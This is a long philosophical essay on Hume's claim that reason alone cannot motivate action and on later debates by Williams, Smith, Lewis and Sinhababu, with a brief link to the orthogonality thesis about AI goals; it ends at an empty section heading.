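# Hume's Belief–Desire Theory of Motivation, Its Modern Defenders, and the Orthogonality Thesis

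## Hume's argument that reason alone cannot motivate, 1739–1740

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) held that reasoning by itself never moves anyone to act. On his account, a passion supplies the motivation, and reasoning at most helps direct it. He argued for this in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, whose first two books came out in 1739 and whose third, on morals, followed in 1740. Philosophers now use the name "Humean theory of motivation" for a family of views that descend from the *Treatise*. These views differ a good deal, and scholars still disagree about which of them Hume would have accepted.

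A belief is a state that represents how things are, and it is mistaken if they are otherwise. A desire is a state that moves a person to bring something about. Desires include cravings, aversions, and wishes so calm that the person hardly feels them. Hume's word is "passion", which matches "desire" only roughly, since he also counts pride and humility as passions and does not think they cause action directly. A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something a person wants as a means. For someone who saves money to travel, saving is an instrumental goal, and travel may be the final one.

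People who think about advanced AI care whether knowledge alone can change what an agent wants. If it can, a machine that learned enough might come to want good things, whatever its makers built it to want. Otherwise, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.

### Two kinds of reasoning

Philosophers before Hume commonly described a fight between reason and passion, and praised people in whom reason won. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Book 2, Hume argues that no such fight takes place. He sets out to prove that reason alone can never be a motive to any act of the will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

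Hume argues by elimination. He holds that all reasoning is either demonstrative, which traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or probable, which draws on experience to find out what causes what. If neither kind moves anyone to act on its own, then reason alone does not move anyone to act.

Hume expects little resistance to the claim that demonstrative reasoning alone cannot motivate action. Such reasoning concerns the world of ideas, whereas willing something involves dealing with real things. He grants that mathematics is useful in engineering and trade, and gives the example of a merchant who totals his accounts with someone. The merchant wants to learn what single sum will have the same effect, in paying his debt and going to market, as all the separate items together. The arithmetic affects his conduct only because it informs him about causes and effects, and he would have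 no use for the total if he had no interest in debts or markets.

That leaves probable reasoning. On Hume's account, a person who expects pain or pleasure from an object feels aversion or attraction to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they take to be its causes or effects. People find these connections by reasoning, so if their reasoning comes out differently, their actions will differ too. Someone who dreads toothache and learns that sugar causes it will start to avoid sugar. But the dread itself comes from the prospect of pain, and without it, learning that sugar rots teeth would not motivate them to avoid sugar. Hume argues that it can never concern us that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both.

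Because reason alone cannot produce an action, Hume infers that it cannot restrain a passion either. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and anything that can supply such an impulse could also produce an action by itself if no passion stood in its way. His best-known sentence comes from this discussion: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". When a person who values her health turns down a second piece of cake, her desire for health has outweighed her desire for cake, and reasoning has only shown her that she could not satisfy both.

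Descartes, Locke, Spinoza, and even the rationalists Samuel Clarke and Ralph Cudworth had already accepted that reason does not engage the passions without help. Simon Blackburn endorses this history in his review of Elizabeth Radcliffe's *Hume, Passion, and Action* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He argues that Hume was original in adding that reason needs the same help to control passions as to arouse them.

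### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume also gives an argument that does not mention impulses. He calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. When he is angry, he says, he no more refers to another object than when he is thirsty, sick, or "more than five foot high". A conflict with truth is a mismatch between an idea and the thing it copies, so a passion, which copies nothing, cannot contradict truth or reason.

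Hume's comparison of anger to height looks like a mistake, because anger is about something, such as a friend's betrayal. Blackburn credits Radcliffe with refuting the charge that Hume overlooked this. One way to save the argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* adopts, is to say that anger responds to the betrayal without representing it. On this view, the belief that the friend lied can be false, but the anger that follows is just a fact about the person who feels it. This works well enough for hunger or a taste for pears, but it is less obviously right for fear, which seems to present its object as dangerous. Someone who thinks that emotions do this will reject Hume's premise.

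Hume thinks people have some excuse for calling a passion unreasonable in only two cases. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar who is not there. Or a person may act on the passion by choosing means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, Hume insists that the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion that accompanies it. When the person corrects the judgment, the passion gives way without resistance. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it is not.

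When a passion involves no such error, reason can neither approve nor condemn it, and Hume gives three examples. He says it is not contrary to reason to let the whole world be destroyed rather than have one's finger scratched, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, or to knowingly prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater. He deliberately includes one preference that is monstrously selfish, one that is absurdly selfless and one that is merely imprudent. Others may condemn the man who puts his finger before the world as harshly as they like, but on Hume's view their condemnation comes from feeling, and they cannot show that he has made a mistake in reasoning.

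Most people have resisted a temptation without feeling that one passion had overcome another, and Hume must explain this experience. He answers that some passions are calm, such as benevolence, resentment, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Because these passions, like reasoning, cause little disturbance in the mind, people confuse the two. He describes strength of mind as the habit of letting calm passions prevail over violent ones.

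Hume's answer is plausible as psychology, but it may be hard to test, because he says that we know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel. If the only evidence for a calm desire is the action it is supposed to explain, then no action could count against the theory, and Blackburn notes that some critics have dismissed the Humean theory as a mere tautology. The objection is weaker for a desire such as that for health or for a child's welfare, which shows itself in many actions over many years, so that one can check whether the pattern holds. The objection still applies to an isolated action, where there is no pattern to check.

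### Knowing virtue and willing it

The argument laid the groundwork for an attack on moral rationalism, the view that people tell right from wrong by reason alone. Clarke had held that denying the wrongness of killing an innocent person is as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3, Hume replies that moral judgments influence what people feel and do, that reason alone never does, and that moral judgments therefore do not come from reason alone. He supports the first premise by appealing to common experience, in which the thought that an act is unjust deters people and the thought of an obligation spurs them on, though the premise does not require that such thoughts always prevail. He adds that if morality had no such influence, there would be no point in teaching it.

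Hume argues that wrongdoing does not consist in the false judgments that go along with an action. He returns to the example of a man who wrongly thinks a distant fruit delicious and then picks the wrong way of getting to it. These are the only two errors the man can make, and we would pity him for them rather than call him wicked. Hume also denies that wickedness is a relation that reason detects between the parties. An acorn drops from an oak, grows up beneath it, and eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. Hume claims that this case contains every relation that reason can find in the murder of a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. He answers the objection that a murderer chooses and a tree does not by saying that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation. That answer is too quick, because a rationalist may well count the relation between a chooser and a victim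 as a different relation. Hume's own view is that one can examine a murder from every side without finding the vice in it, until one looks at one's own disapproval.

Hume makes a more durable argument between these examples. The rationalists claimed that eternal relations of right and wrong bind every rational being, including God. Hume replies that even if they found such relations, they would still have to prove a connection between the relation and the will so necessary that it takes effect in every well-disposed mind, however immensely those minds differ in other ways. As he puts it, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He argues that nobody can prove such a connection, because we learn what causes what only from experience, and examining a moral truth will not reveal how it would affect a mind we have never encountered.

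This demand does not depend on the doctrine that reason is inert, as Hume indicates by presenting the point about causes as an addition to what he has already proved. It also establishes less than that doctrine. It shows that no one can prove in advance that moral knowledge would move every mind that had it, but not that a mind could have the knowledge and remain unmoved. Many of Hume's successors hold a bolder view, the separability claim, that it is possible to hold any belief, including a moral one, without the matching desire. Hume's remark about virtue comes close to this claim but does not quite state it.

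That remark seems to conflict with the syllogism, which relies on moral judgments influencing those who make them. The two are consistent if "knowing virtue" means what the rationalist means by it, merely grasping a relation, and if an actual moral judgment already involves a feeling of approval or blame. Many readers have gone further and concluded that for Hume moral judgments are not beliefs at all. Rachel Cohon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, advises caution because Hume denies that moral judgments are products of reason alone, but he also recognises many beliefs that are not products of reason alone, such as those that come directly from the senses.

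### Can a belief create a desire?

The most serious difficulty for the whole argument comes from Hume himself. In Book 3 he allows that reason can influence conduct in two ways: it can discover the means to something a person already wants, and it can excite a passion by informing the person that a suitable object exists. He states the same idea at greater length in Book 1, in *Of the influence of belief*. If only present pains and pleasures moved us, he writes, we would see disasters coming and do nothing to avoid them. If every passing idea of good or evil moved us, we would never have a moment's peace. Hume holds that nature has taken a middle course, in which ideas we believe influence the passions as actual sensations do, only more weakly, and idle fancies have no influence. When a skater learns that the ice is thin and becomes afraid, it looks very much as though a belief has produced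 a passion.

Whether the skater is a counterexample depends on which of two claims we take Hume to be defending. The action claim is that every action is motivated by a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. The skater is consistent with this claim, because the belief leads to action through a desire to get off the ice. The reasoning claim is that reasoning can produce a new desire only from a desire the reasoner already has. The skater may be a counterexample to this claim, because the fear is new and Hume mentions no earlier desire that produced it.

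Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought beliefs can motivate. In their recent encyclopedia entry *David Hume*, Qu and Radcliffe explain that on the traditional reading, reasoning produces beliefs, so if reason is inert, beliefs are too, and motivation always requires a desire as well. They list Peter Kail, Cohon, Charles Pigden, Constantine Sandis and David Owen as opponents of this reading, who cite the passages about the prospect of pain and pleasure to argue that Hume thought beliefs can motivate.

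One way to reconcile those passages with the rest is to read "reason" as the activity of comparing ideas, not the beliefs that result. That activity might produce no passion even if some of the beliefs do, just as bread can feed people although the activity of baking does not. This reading also repairs the syllogism about morals. As Cohon notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the syllogism as usually read needs a doubtful principle: if one thing alone cannot produce an effect, it alone cannot produce anything else that does. By that principle, baking could not produce bread, because bread feeds people and baking alone does not. If Hume is talking about activities, he needs to conclude only that telling right from wrong is a different activity from comparing ideas, because only the first stirs the passions.

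Sandis (2009), in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, offers a different repair, on which only beliefs that come from reason alone are inert. Other beliefs, including moral ones, depend partly on sentiment and can move people. Sandis also objects that Hume says elsewhere in the *Treatise* that anything may produce anything, and that only experience tells us what does. Hume therefore cannot rule out, ahead of the evidence, that a product of pure reasoning could cause an action. Sandis illustrates the problem with a parody by Francis Snare, "No fish interests me; trout do interest me; therefore trout are not fish." The argument is valid, but anyone who is interested in trout has a counterexample to its first premise. A rationalist can likewise reply to Hume that if reason discovers moral truths, and moral truths move people, then reason sometimes moves people. To block that reply,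 Hume needs reason to be inert by necessity, but his survey of merchants and causes shows at most that it was inert in the cases he examined. His principle about causation, which he used against the rationalists' universal law of the will, counts equally against any universal law of his own.

The traditional reading still has defenders. In *The inertness of reason and Hume's legacy*, Radcliffe (2012) argues that present-day Humeans hold that motivation requires both belief and desire, and also that beliefs do not produce desires. On the revised reading, Hume would therefore disagree with them. Radcliffe grants that this reading fits the *Treatise*, read in a certain way, but finds no support for it in Hume's later books, where Hume traces all motivation to "taste", which Radcliffe distinguishes from belief. Qu and Radcliffe add that, for Hume, belief may influence conduct only where passions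 or desires are already present.

News of thin ice frightens a skater who is averse to drowning, and whether this example fits Hume's claim about reasoning depends on how we describe that aversion. Hume calls the perception of pain and pleasure the chief spring of all the mind's actions, and says that it is implanted there. If being built to shrink from pain amounts to having a standing desire to avoid it, then the fear grew out of an existing desire and Hume's claim survives. If it is only a tendency to acquire desires, then a belief together with that tendency has produced a desire where there was none. Hume does not settle which description is correct, and he had little reason to ask. On either description, the belief has its effect because of how the skater's mind is made. Hume gives no example of a belief that would arouse the same passion in any mind, however it was made.

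### Whether Hume was a Humean about means and ends

Today a "Humean" about rationality is usually an instrumentalist, someone who holds that reason cannot criticise a person's final goals but does require the person to take the means to them. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume himself held the much more extreme view that there is no practical reasoning at all, not even from ends to means.

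Millgram's case rests on what Hume's arguments would have to prove to be valid. Their conclusion is that no reasoning, including reasoning about means, yields a motive. Suppose someone wants a persimmon for its taste and then learns that it is unripe. Most people will stop wanting it, because people happen to work that way. On Hume's strict view, someone who still wanted it would be making no mistake. Nor would someone who wants the persimmon, knows that it is on top of the refrigerator, has no competing wish, and feels no inclination to fetch it. In Hume's metaphor of reason as a slave, reason supplies information but does not direct how it is used.

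On this reading, Hume's premises seem to assume his conclusion. They leave no room for reasoning about what to do as a third kind, alongside the demonstrative and the probable, or for a single state of mind that both represents the world and moves its owner. Millgram finds the explanation in Hume's theory of ideas. Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which get their content by resembling what they come from. In the body of the *Treatise*, the only way to vary a picture without changing what it depicts is to make it more or less vivid. A faint picture of a golden mountain is a daydream, and a vivid one is a belief in the mountain. A desire for the mountain has no place on that scale, since adding evidence makes a belief more vivid but never turns it into a desire. Hume therefore had to conclude that desires picture nothing. Millgram infers that modern philosophers, who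 have given up the picture theory, cannot borrow the arguments that depend on it.

This diagnosis fits Hume's argument about representation better than his argument about causes. People are not moved by a causal connection when they are indifferent to both the cause and the effect, and that observation does not depend on any theory of mental pictures. Without the picture theory, however, we can no longer be sure that there are only two kinds of reasoning.

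Hume's text does not settle whether the instrumentalist or the sceptic reads him correctly. Cohon notes that Hume never says whether it is contrary to reason to fail to take the known means to one's end, and that he does not include this failure in his list of extreme preferences. Both sides agree that for Hume reason cannot assess final goals.

Hume did not repeat the arguments in his later works. In the moral *Enquiry* of 1751 he asserts that reason alone does not motivate, but omits the *Treatise*'s arguments for it. His *Dissertation on the Passions* of 1757, which reworks Book 2 of the *Treatise*, leaves out more than 85 per cent of the original according to Qu and Radcliffe, including the arguments that reason alone does not motivate and that it cannot oppose a passion. He had already withdrawn, in the Appendix to the *Treatise*, the claim that ideas of the same object can differ only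 in vividness.

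## Williams on reasons and Smith on belief and desire, 1979–2024

Hume asked what moves people to act, and the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) took a similar approach to the question of when a person has a reason to act. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1979) argued for the reasons claim, that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from that person's existing motivations could lead to it. He called those motivations the person's subjective motivational set, or S. It contains desires in the ordinary sense, as well as loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value things, none of which has to be selfish.

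Some desires in S give no reason to act, because they rest on a mistake. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. If he drinks it, his desire and false belief still explain what he did, and he acted rationally relative to that belief.

S also changes over time. For Williams, deliberation includes much more than finding means to ends. A person may work out which of two desires to satisfy first, or decide what would make for an entertaining evening. Someone who vividly imagines the job he has been trying to get may stop wanting it, and imagination can also create new desires. Williams accepts that there is no fixed boundary between this kind of thinking and inspiration or conversion.

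Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his S would lead him to enlist. His family would not withdraw their claim if they learned this. They mean an external reason, one that Owen has whatever his motivations are.

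Williams argues that if something is a reason for Owen to enlist, then Owen could enlist for that reason, and it would help to explain what he did. An external reason cannot explain this by itself, since it would exist even if Owen had no motivation to enlist. To act on it, he would have to come to believe in it and so acquire a new motivation. His family's rhetoric might move him, but a defender of external reasons wants him to be moved because he has considered the matter correctly. Owen would therefore have to reach the new motivation by deliberation, and he has no motivation to start from. If he had one, he would have had an internal reason all along. Williams allows people to call someone like Owen selfish or inconsiderate, but he regards the further charge of irrationality as "bluff".

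Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, objected that doubts about whether reason can motivate presuppose a doubt about whether reason tells us what to do. If reason requires concern for others, for example, a rational person will be moved by that requirement, and anyone unmoved is to that extent irrational. Williams seems to exclude this possibility by taking a narrow view of what deliberation can do. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, reports that Williams later said he had "no basic disagreement" with Korsgaard on this point. She had allowed that if pure reason can move us, we must have a capacity to be moved by it, and that this capacity would belong to S. This reply saves the reasons claim but makes it much weaker, because a Kantian could now accept it and add that every rational being's S includes a capacity to be moved by morality. Williams doubted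 that, and thought the burden of proof was on his opponents.

### Smith's argument from goals

Williams was writing about normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an action. The philosopher Michael Smith defends Hume's view of motivating reasons, the states of mind that explain why someone acted. The man who drinks the petrol has a motivating reason but no normative one. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith makes the action claim precise by holding that a motivating reason to do something consists of a desire for some end and a belief that doing the thing would achieve it. For example, a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in.

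Neither Williams nor Smith thinks that people deliberate by inspecting their own desires. Someone who gives money to a beggar usually thinks about the beggar. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, compares a person's motivations to the eyes, which make sight possible without appearing in the visual field. Smith likewise says that the desire stays in the background while the person attends to someone else's need.

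Smith's argument for the action claim has three premises:

1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

It follows that every motivating reason involves a desire. The second and third premises rely on the idea of direction of fit, which Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, illustrate with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home without the eggs on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down eggs the man never bought, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, which should match the world, and desires are like the list, which the world should be made to match.

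Smith replaces this metaphor with a rough account of how the two states behave. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and to dispose the person to bring p about. For example, someone who sees that the kettle is empty stops believing that it is full, but if they want it to be full, they go to the tap to fill it.

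This argument does not show where desires come from. In *Reason and Desire* (1988), Smith draws an analogy with inference. A person who believes that p, and that p implies q, may come to believe q. The first two beliefs rationally explain the third, but nobody would call them motives for it. Smith says a belief might likewise rationally give rise to a desire without being a motive, because only a state that embodies a goal can be a motive.

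Smith discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a man who realises that his heel is on someone's gouty toe and comes to want to move his foot. The realisation may have produced this desire directly, or the man may already have wanted not to hurt people. Smith thinks our ordinary ways of explaining desires do not settle which is true. Either way, the man moves his foot because he wants to, so the action claim can be true even if the reasoning claim, that reasoning produces new desires only from old ones, is false.

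### Can one state be both?

Sobel and Copp argue that Smith's account of belief is either wrong or circular. A driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle. She has a perception with the content that the road is wet, but she knows that such appearances mislead, and she has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The perception would drive out her belief only if she took it to be accurate. But taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, so adding this condition would make Smith's explanation of belief circular. Sobel and Copp also argue that a desire can disappear when, on Smith's account, it should persist, as when a fair-weather fan really wants the 49ers to win but loses that desire once they start losing.

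In 1988 Smith had put the point differently, saying that a mismatch with the world is a ground for changing a belief but not a goal. This version handles the puddle case, since an appearance the driver knows to be false gives her no ground for changing her mind. Sobel and Copp also reject accounts of this kind. They think beliefs ought to follow the evidence because of what beliefs are, so this norm cannot be what makes a state a belief.

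These objections do not show that beliefs and desires are the same. Sobel and Copp think the two probably differ in many roles, including their roles in inference, and Smith accepts that there are such roles. But his third premise becomes harder to defend if many roles distinguish belief from desire, because one state might then have some of the roles of each.

Some of Hume's opponents say that moral beliefs are both beliefs and desires. Philosophers call such a state a "besire". Smith (1989) names John McDowell and Mark Platts as philosophers who think that cognitive states, properly understood, may constitute motivating reasons on their own. Smith first responded that a besire is incoherent, because the perception that not-p would make it tend both to vanish, as a belief that p does, and to endure, as a desire that p does.

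Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, answers that the two roles concern different contents. A woman who believes that adultery is wrong would give up this belief if she met a decisive reason against it. The belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. A state with these two roles involves no contradiction, so Smith needs another argument against besires.

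His other argument is that it is always possible to hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. A severely depressed man may still judge that he ought to answer his friends' letters but feel no inclination to do so. A weak-willed person may attend to facts that used to motivate her and remain unmoved. If the belief and the motivation were one state, neither person could lose the motivation and keep the belief. According to the separability claim, a person can hold any belief without the matching desire.

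Bromwich objects that such people may say they hold the moral belief without holding it. She cites clinical studies that found that depressed people have irrational thoughts and take an unduly negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their future, so depression might damage their moral judgment as well as their motivation. But seeing everything too negatively is different from losing one's moral beliefs. A man who reproaches himself every day for neglecting his friends still seems to believe that he ought to write to them.

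Smith's examples make it likely that human beings can hold moral beliefs without being moved by them, but they do not establish the separability claim for every belief and every possible mind. Something has gone wrong in the people he describes, so the examples also leave open the possibility that a fully rational person would always be moved by their moral beliefs, as Smith thinks.

### The moral problem

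Smith's view of the fully rational person is part of his solution to a puzzle about three claims that each seem plausible. According to moral cognitivism, moral judgments are beliefs, and Smith adds that they concern objective matters of fact. According to judgment internalism, which is different from Williams's internalism about reasons, moral judgments motivate by their own force. According to the Humean theory, motivation requires a desire, which is distinct from any belief. The first two claims imply that certain beliefs necessarily bring desires with them, which the third seems to rule out.

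Some philosophers resolve the puzzle by denying that moral judgments are beliefs. Others deny judgment internalism and say that moral education gives most people a separate desire to do what they think right. McDowell and Platts instead reject the Humean theory.

Smith keeps all three claims, but he qualifies judgment internalism to say that a person who judges that an act is right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Strandberg (2024) explains this solution in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*. If an act is right, there is a normative reason to do it. People have normative reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, all the relevant true beliefs, and a completely coherent and unified set of desires. So to believe that an act is right is to believe that one would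 want to do it if one were fully rational.

Suppose two people each believe that they would want to keep a promise if their desires were fully coherent, but only one of them wants to keep it. Smith counts the other's lack of that desire, given her belief, as a kind of incoherence. A rational person in her position would tend to acquire the missing desire, so her belief would create a desire without help from an earlier one. But she could also restore coherence by giving up the belief, and coherence alone does not determine which she should change. Smith's solution keeps Hume's claim that action requires a desire but abandons his claim that reasoning cannot create a desire without an earlier one. This is why Neil Sinhababu, a later defender of Hume, complains that Smith concedes too much to Kant.

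In 2024 Frank Jackson questioned whether judgments of rightness are about what one would want with full information. A doctor can give her patient drug A, B or C. She knows that one of A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot find out which. Drug B will very probably cure him partially. Jackson thinks that she morally ought to give him B. Yet she knows that if she had all the facts, she would want to give him whichever of A and C is the cure. So when she judges that B is right, she cannot mean that she would want to give it if she were fully informed. Smith separates what a person has reason to do given the facts from what is best given her expectations. Jackson replies that distinguishing two senses of "ought" is not enough, because people who disagree about this case disagree about ethics, not about words.

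### Would rational agents agree?

For morality to be objective, Smith also needs fully rational agents to want the same things. Otherwise what is right would depend on the desires each agent happened to start with, which Smith thinks are too arbitrary to justify anything. In *The Moral Problem* he therefore expects the desires of all fully rational agents to converge, whatever they wanted before. Hills notes in *Why Prefer a System of Desires* that Smith expands Williams's forms of deliberation to include trying to make one's desires systematically justifiable as a whole.

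Williams does not expect convergence, because he thinks people deliberate from the S they actually have, and two people who deliberate faultlessly from different sets may end up with different reasons. If no amount of sound deliberation would lead a thoroughly selfish man to care about strangers, Williams would say that he has no reason to help them, and that the fault in such people is usually something other than irrationality. Smith would say that if all fully rational agents would want to help, then the man has a reason to help and would want to do so himself if he were fully rational.

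Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, admits that his argument for convergence failed. He had expected that as people got better at critical thinking, their beliefs about what is desirable would converge and their desires would follow. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's arguments as carefully as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could agree on. Each has a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Smith could say which of them started from bad premises only if he already knew what is desirable, and he was relying on convergence to establish that.

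Smith needs all possible rational beings to converge in their desires, and requiring each being's desires to be coherent does not guarantee that. Agreement among all actual people would not be enough, because even if they all wanted only pleasure, people in some other possible world might all want something else.

Smith still regards the three-part puzzle as the central problem about the nature of morality. He still thinks that Hume was right about motivation and that moral facts give people reasons that do not depend on what they happen to want. But he now tries to derive those reasons from what it is to be an agent.

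Smith borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, successfully gets its nourishment at its host's expense. Smith says the best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, and would do so in other circumstances too. A Humean would say that an ideal agent needs only coherent desires, full knowledge of means and self-control. Smith argues that such an agent's success would be fragile. She might act on her present desires in ways that frustrate her later ones. Other agents might also thwart her, unless their desires happened to fit with hers, she could dominate them, or she lived out of their reach.

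Smith therefore gives ideal agents two further desires. They want everyone to have the ability to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and they want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. He also supposes that ideal agents live among others like themselves. If he is right, all possible ideal agents share these two desires, and everyone has reasons to help others and not to interfere with them.

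This is a much narrower convergence than Smith defended in 1994. Ideal agents can otherwise want quite different things, and he now says he was wrong to be troubled by this. He has come closer to Williams on how people should spend their lives, apart from morality.

The new argument may show that someone who lacks these two desires is a worse example of an agent, just as a parasite that cannot feed is a worse parasite, but it does not follow that she could reason her way to having them. A ruthless agent who dominates everyone else might agree that her success would collapse if she lost her power, and conclude that she should guard it more carefully. Smith would say that she is open to reasoned criticism, but that is because he has made the two desires part of his standard for an ideal agent. He acknowledges that he has not yet shown this standard to be the best one, and that his argument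 leaves the content and weight of the two moral reasons extremely vague.

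## Lewis's proof and Sinhababu's stronger theory, 1988–2026

Smith allows a belief about what is right to create a desire in a rational person. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) tried to prove that one exact version of this link is impossible. In this version, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. If a woman is 70 per cent confident that it would be good for her brother to move home, her desire for him to do so has a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

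Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of the move is the average desirability of the ways it might turn out, each weighted by how likely it is if he moves. Learning that he will move does not change these weights, so Lewis argued that it does not change the desirability either. If her desire always equals her confidence that the move would be good, then learning that he will move cannot change that confidence. "He will move" and "the move would be good" must therefore be probabilistically independent.

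Some evidence removes this independence. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the 1988 proof is complicated and that Lewis gave a simpler one in a 1996 sequel. Suppose the woman gives a probability of one half to the proposition that he moves and one half to the proposition that the move would be good, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four possible combinations then has a probability of one quarter. She then learns that at least one of the propositions is true. This rules out the case in which he does not move and the move would not be good, and leaves the other three at one third each. Her confidence that the move would be good rises to two thirds, but her confidence that it would be good given that he moves is still one half.

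Huw Price replied in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989) that desire should match the second of these numbers, which stays at one half throughout. Campbell reports in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017) that Lewis answered that Price's formula commits all rational agents to valuing the same objective good. Lewis thought this view was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism, but he did not try to refute it. Campbell objects that each agent could have a different standard of goodness and still satisfy the formula.

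Other views also escape the proof. Hájek and Pettit point out that if "the move would be good" means "I approve of the move", the proposition changes with the woman's attitudes, but the proof works only if it stays fixed. Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that every proposition can be coherently learned on its own, and the odd piece of news in the proof may be one that the woman could not learn that way.

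Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Lewis's assumption that learning something leaves its desirability unchanged. On the usual reading of Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and something already known is no longer news. They still reject the view Lewis attacked, but they use a different example. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and we want both saved about twice as much as we want Ann saved. If desire equalled confidence, our confidence that saving both would be good would have to be nearly 2, which is impossible because no probability exceeds 1.

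Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that desire should match expected goodness, which allows for degrees of goodness. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that this proposal also fails outside trivial cases, given three further conditions. The dispute is about exact formulas, so whoever is right, a person might still acquire some desire for a thing by coming to believe it is good.

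### Sinhababu's two principles

Neil Sinhababu denies that human beings can do even this by reasoning unless they already have a suitable desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), he combines the action claim with the reasoning claim that Smith gave up. His first principle is that action requires a desire and a belief about means, and no other mental state. His second, "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a desire only if the premises include a desire.

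Sinhababu made both principles more exact in his book *Humean Nature* (2017). On his account, a person is motivated to do something if and only if she desires some end and believes that doing it would make that end more likely. Reasoning creates a desire for a means if and only if it combines a desire for an end with a belief that the means would make the end more likely, and it removes such a desire if and only if it breaks up that combination. The 2009 principle about reasoning did not rule out reasoning from an old desire to a new final goal, but in the 2017 version reasoning produces only desires for means. "Means" here includes parts of the end, as going to the theatre might be part of an entertaining evening.

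Both versions allow final goals to change. Hunger, for example, comes and goes, but nobody reasons their way into or out of it.

Sinhababu thinks the action claim alone has little bearing on morality. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) explains that people who hold that moral judgments are beliefs with their own motivating force can accept Smith's theory without giving anything up, because it lets the belief create the desire. Sinhababu says the passions would then be the slaves of reason, and he accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians". Scholars who think Hume let some beliefs arouse passions would dispute the historical accuracy of this charge.

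### How to recognise a desire

If "desire" just means whatever moves people to act, the action claim is trivially true. Sinhababu avoids this by describing several effects of desire that one can look for separately. A hungry man is motivated to eat. He is also pleased to hear that dinner is ready and displeased to hear that it is not. When he walks into a kitchen, he notices the pie on the table rather than the grain of the wood. The sight and smell of the pie strengthen his motivation and his feelings.

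Sinhababu also divides desires into positive desires and aversions, which feel different. A positive desire brings delight when success looks likely and disappointment when it does not. An aversion, such as the wish not to miss a flight, brings relief or anxiety instead.

These effects give Humeans evidence for calm passions besides the actions that those passions explain. A desire can cause feelings even when there is no occasion to act on it, and it can motivate action without any feeling. For example, Sinhababu's aversion to being naked in public makes him uncomfortable when he vividly imagines it, but he feels nothing when the same aversion motivates him to get dressed each morning.

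Sinhababu uses the effect of vividness to explain weakness of will. In his example, he is watching a repeat of *Buffy* at two in the morning, although he judges that he should go to bed because he wants to attend a workshop the next day. The programme is in front of him and the workshop is not, so his desire to keep watching becomes strong enough to control what he does. He argues that vividness increases a desire's hold on attention less than it increases its motivational strength. The calmer desire to attend the workshop therefore still directs his thoughts when he considers what would be best, and he tells himself to stop while he goes on watching.

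These effects of desire are less closely linked than Sinhababu suggests. He holds that the more strongly we desire something, the more we enjoy imagining it, in rough proportion. Yet people enjoy daydreams of revenge or adultery that they would never act on, even if they could do so safely. He could answer that a stronger aversion holds them back, but that aversion ought to make the daydream unpleasant too, unless they leave out the parts that would trouble them.

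### Obligation as aversion

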